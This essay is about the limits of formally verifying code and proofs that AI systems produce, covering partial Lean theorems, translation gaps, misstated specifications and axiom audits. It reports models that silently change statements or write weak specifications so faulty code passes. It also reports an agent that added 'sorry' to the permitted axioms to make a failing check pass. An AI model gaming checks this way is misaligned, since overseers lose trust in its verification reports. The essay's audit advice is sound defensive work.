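In February 2026, an automated prover called Aleph proved two theorems about this function, one showing that it returns at most `max` and the other that it returns at most `current − target`. Klaus and colleagues present the second as a bound on the function in general, but the Lean theorem covers only the case where the optional argument is `none`. The general claim is true, because the function always takes the smallest of its limits, but this theorem doesn't prove it. A function that always returned 0 would also satisfy both theorems, but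 the protocol would then never shrink anything. Four other theorems about the function still contained `sorry` in the public repository when the paper appeared in May.

The translators also cover only part of Rust. Aeneas could not handle Plonky3's generic function `fold_matrix`, so the researchers rewrote its mathematical core as a simpler function, `fold_step`. They proved that none of the 13 arithmetic operations in `fold_step` overflows and that its result matches the definition in ArkLib, a library of formal cryptographic definitions. However, Plonky3's users run `fold_matrix`, and the Lean proof doesn't cover the researchers' judgement that the two functions are equivalent. The translation rules can be wrong too. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis that found differences between Hax's output and the original Rust for certain patterns, and they avoided those patterns.

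Differential fuzzing can check for either kind of mismatch with little effort. It runs the formal model and the original program on the same generated inputs, as in the comparison of the two Python interpreters. Ganguly and colleagues used the same idea to test their translations from Rust. Tolmach and Klaus point out that it can't prove the model and the program equivalent, but it would probably expose a formal model that lacked a common error path.

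Category Labs chose a simpler translation for its C++ proofs. Its tool copies the program's syntax tree into Rocq almost unchanged, and a separate framework defines what each C++ construct does. This leaves less room for error in the translation, but the proofs must handle pointers and memory, which Aeneas removes.

### Specifications that match the code instead of the request

Even a perfect translation leaves the question of what to prove. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) calls the distance between a request and its formal version the intent-specification gap. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test in which models had to formalize a wrong step in a calculation: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) One model wrote, in essence:

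```
theorem step (x : Nat) (given : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

`Nat` is the type of whole numbers from zero up, and no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The condition can never hold, so Lean accepts a proof of the false conclusion, just as LiquidHaskell accepts a version of `average` whose precondition no list can satisfy. All the specially trained models in that test made silent changes of this kind, and the models best at formalizing correct statements made the most.

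*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested another way that code can mislead a model, by giving models a requirement in English and a program that might not meet it. When the program was wrong, the models sometimes wrote a specification that was very weak or that repeated the program's mistake, and the program then passed verification. More elaborate prompts reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Reasoning about the program in ordinary language was a better way to predict whether it met the requirement.

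The TypeScript function `priceOf` shows how the wrong thing can be proved. One version returns zero if a product doesn't exist. A model that reads this code may write the specification "returns the product's price, or zero if there is no such product" and easily prove it. The code would then provably meet its specification, but the shop would still charge nothing for products whose names were misspelled.

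### A formal request that the user can confirm

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a system that involves the user before any code is checked. Astrogator works with Ansible, a language for configuring computers remotely. It turns the user's request into a formal query that resembles English but has an exact meaning. The user confirms that the query expresses the request, and a verifier then checks a model's Ansible program against the query.

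The user doesn't need to know Ansible, which is useful because errors in Ansible programs can be subtle. One task was to set an environment variable, a named value that programs can read. The usual method is to find the line in a settings file that starts with the variable's name and replace it. Some generated programs searched for `key` instead of `key=`, so they could also overwrite the line for a different variable called `keys`. A test on a computer without such a variable would have passed. Astrogator uses symbolic interpretation, which follows a program with unknowns in place of actual values, so one analysis can cover many starting conditions.

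Councilman and colleagues tested Astrogator on programs that language models had written for 21 tasks. It verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. If 50 of 100 generated programs were correct, Astrogator would verify about 42 of them. Even if it accepted every incorrect program it failed to identify, it would accept only four, so at least nine in ten accepted programs would be correct. A user who doesn't know Ansible could hardly do as well by reading the code. But 21 tasks in one specialised language are a small sample, and the figures measure the verifier's accuracy, not whether users notice a query that misstates their request.

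The paper also acknowledges that a program can satisfy a query the user has confirmed and still not be what the user wanted. It treats the user's intent as the set of all programs that the user would accept, and the query as the set of all programs that satisfy it. If the request is accurate but incomplete, the second set contains the first and is larger. For example, a request to create a file at a certain path leaves out who owns the file and who may read it, so a program that lets everyone read the file can satisfy the query even if the user wanted the file to be private.

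For general-purpose specification languages, which are harder for users to read, *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) has a language model translate the specification back into plain English. This model isn't given the original requirement, so it can't simply repeat it. A second model then judges whether the translation and the requirement express the same guarantee. Amster and Baker also assembled 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq to measure how often such judgements are right. This needs measuring because, in a study of Verus specifications that Tolmach and Klaus cite, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

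### Comparing the code with the model's own description

Before writing code, a language model usually describes what the code will do. In *From Dependency to Compositionality*, Pareschi (2026) proposes a program that would parse this description with a formal grammar, convert it into a type, and check whether the code has that type. The user would only have to read and approve the description.

The paper's example is a function in Solidity, a language for programs that run on a blockchain. The function changes the smallest deposit that a contract accepts. The table compares a version from a deployed contract with one that a language model wrote:

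| | Deployed version | Generated version |
|---|---|---|
| Only the owner may call it | Yes | Yes |
| It rejects amounts that are too small | Yes | No |
| It changes the minimum deposit | Yes | Yes |
| It records the change as an event | Yes | No |

The Solidity compiler accepts both, because its types don't express these requirements. In Pareschi's scheme, the generated version would have a different type from the expected one, and comparing the two types would show what was missing. Since the description comes first, a checker could report the problem while the model was still writing the function.

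Nobody has built this for code, and Pareschi calls it "a direction, not a result". In the example, Pareschi assigned the types by hand and took the expected type from the deployed code instead of from a description. A grammar-based parser handled 97.7% of 2,922 sentences from four language models, but parsing a sentence is easier than turning it into the right type.

Under the usual rule for comparing refinement types, a function that accepts more inputs can stand in for one that accepts fewer. If a checker treated "the amount is large enough" as a condition on the input, the generated version would therefore pass on that point, because it also accepts smaller amounts. The type has to record that the function itself rejects small amounts, and the paper leaves that part informal.

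Pareschi names two limits that would remain in a finished system. If the model omits a requirement from both the description and the code, they still match. For instance, "this function updates the minimum deposit" accurately describes the faulty version. The model also has to write the description before the code, because a description written afterwards could just restate what the code does.

### Four questions for an auditor

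The mathematician Kevin Buzzard drew up a list of questions for people who read that a theorem "was checked in Lean". The occasion was OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, of which about 45% came with Lean code. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains the questions, which are just as useful for proofs about programs:

| Question | How an auditor can answer it |
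|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Read the statement and the definitions it depends on |
| Does the code compile? | Run Lean in a sandbox |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Check for altered statements and unproved assumptions |
| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? | Check the proof with other kernels |

Only the first requires judgement, and it is the most important one for auditors not to skip. In around 38 of 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw the code next to the paper could easily have assumed so. In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) found a similar problem in a joint project on fast multiplication. The project's website displayed five of its ten goals as proved, but two of those proofs covered only particular numerical cases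 of the general claim.

Some misstatements are easy to detect. Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows all the numbers to be zero, which makes it false. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would be found. Errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Lean's conventions can cause such errors because Lean gives every operation a result, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. For example, the square root of a negative number is 0, and so is any number divided by zero. A Lean theorem about `average` could therefore cover the empty list and give it an average of 0, although nobody had decided that 0 was the right answer.

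Answering the second question can require powerful hardware, though it sounds trivial. When Anthropic invited Buzzard to examine 13 million lines of Lean that prove the real Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He couldn't vouch for any of it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He recommends compiling Lean code in a sandbox because compilation can run other code, which might delete files.

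The fourth question covers attacks like the one that used the July soundness bug. De Moura told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that there will soon be a third verified proof checker.

Agreement between kernels does not show that the right thing was proved. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an audit of 26 Lean files that support pages on a website written by a language model. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

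For software, an auditor also needs to ask whether the Lean program behaves like the one that people run, a question that doesn't arise in pure mathematics. The answer could be a description of the translator, the results of differential fuzzing, or an admission that a language model wrote the formal model. In the Agent SDK case, it would be the last of these.

### Finding assumptions that nobody proved

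Lean can answer part of the third question automatically. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and it also reveals any use of `sorry`. Ordinary proofs use at most three standard axioms, so anything else needs an explanation. Artificial Wasteland warns that the list `lake check` prints combines the axioms of everything it examined, so it can't show what a particular theorem depends on.

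The command doesn't list assumptions stated in the theorem itself. A proof of "if the sorting function is correct, then the search function works" may use only standard axioms, even if the sorting function is wrong. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project that made an unproved premise an explicit condition of its theorem. This recorded the premise honestly, but the project then had to rely on other checks and human reviewers to notice such conditions.

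Assumptions like this one are normal in work on real systems. Category Labs' proof about transaction fees assumes seven properties of the software that executes transactions, mostly about how a transaction can affect balances. The company discloses them and hopes to prove them later. Someone who read only the claim "we proved that every transaction can pay its fee" wouldn't know about them.

Auditing tools can help identify which of a theorem's conditions its proof uses. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a script that does this by following the proof through everything it depends on. Such a check is useful because a condition often stays in a statement after a revised proof no longer needs it. Aleph similarly observed that the bound by `max` in `shrink` holds without the condition that `current` exceeds `target`, since a failed subtraction returns no value.

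The agent must not be able to change the audit. In the project on MIP\* = RE, an agent that was supposed to repair a failing check instead added `sorry` to the list of permitted axioms, which would have made the check pass. Another audit detected the change after 14 minutes, and the project restored the list and proved the missing lemma. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), about agents that write Rocq proofs for real-time systems, runs its audit in a separate process, so nothing an agent does to its own copy of Rocq can affect the result. The audit also checks that the agent has left the lemma's statement unchanged, as the benchmarks do to exclude empty answers.

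### Is the specification easier to read than the code?

Defenders of formal verification can reply that someone always has to check code against its purpose, and that a short specification is easier to check than a long program. Mickus and Petkevičius explain that once the kernel has accepted a proof, the lemmas inside it can't make the final theorem false, however strange they are. A reviewer therefore needs to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

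Checking only the definitions that matter can leave much less to read. The Lean files behind a recent proof about finite groups contain more than 250,000 lines, and Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of them hold those definitions. That is still a long and difficult text, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the finite groups carefully.

Programmers care whether the specification is easier to check than the code, and that depends on the program. Category Labs proved that an earlier version of its parallel transaction code gives the same result as running the transactions one at a time. That property fits in a sentence, while the code is complicated and hard to review. Sorting, caching and most optimisation are similar, since a simple, slow version of the program can serve as the specification. The advantage is much smaller for `priceOf`. An exact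 specification of which price to return, and what to do when there isn't one, is about as long as the function, and a reader who would miss the mistake in the code might also miss it in the specification.

Omissions are hard to see in either text. The theorem about fees was the right one to prove, and Category Labs had stated it correctly. An internal review later found that the software was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. This didn't violate the theorem, because a cancelled transaction still pays its fee. The company has since written down a second property that would have ruled this out, but thought of it only after seeing the problem.

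*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes agents building verified checkers for the output of SMT solvers, concludes that people should now focus on specifications. Category Labs likewise advises engineers to learn enough Rocq or Lean to judge whether a statement is the right one. A reviewer can also reverse the search for counterexamples by having an agent look for a bad program that satisfies the specification. For lean-zip's round-trip theorem, the agent might return a compressor that copies its input. The kernel can confirm that this program meets the specification, and someone who can't read Lean can see that it isn't what anyone wanted.
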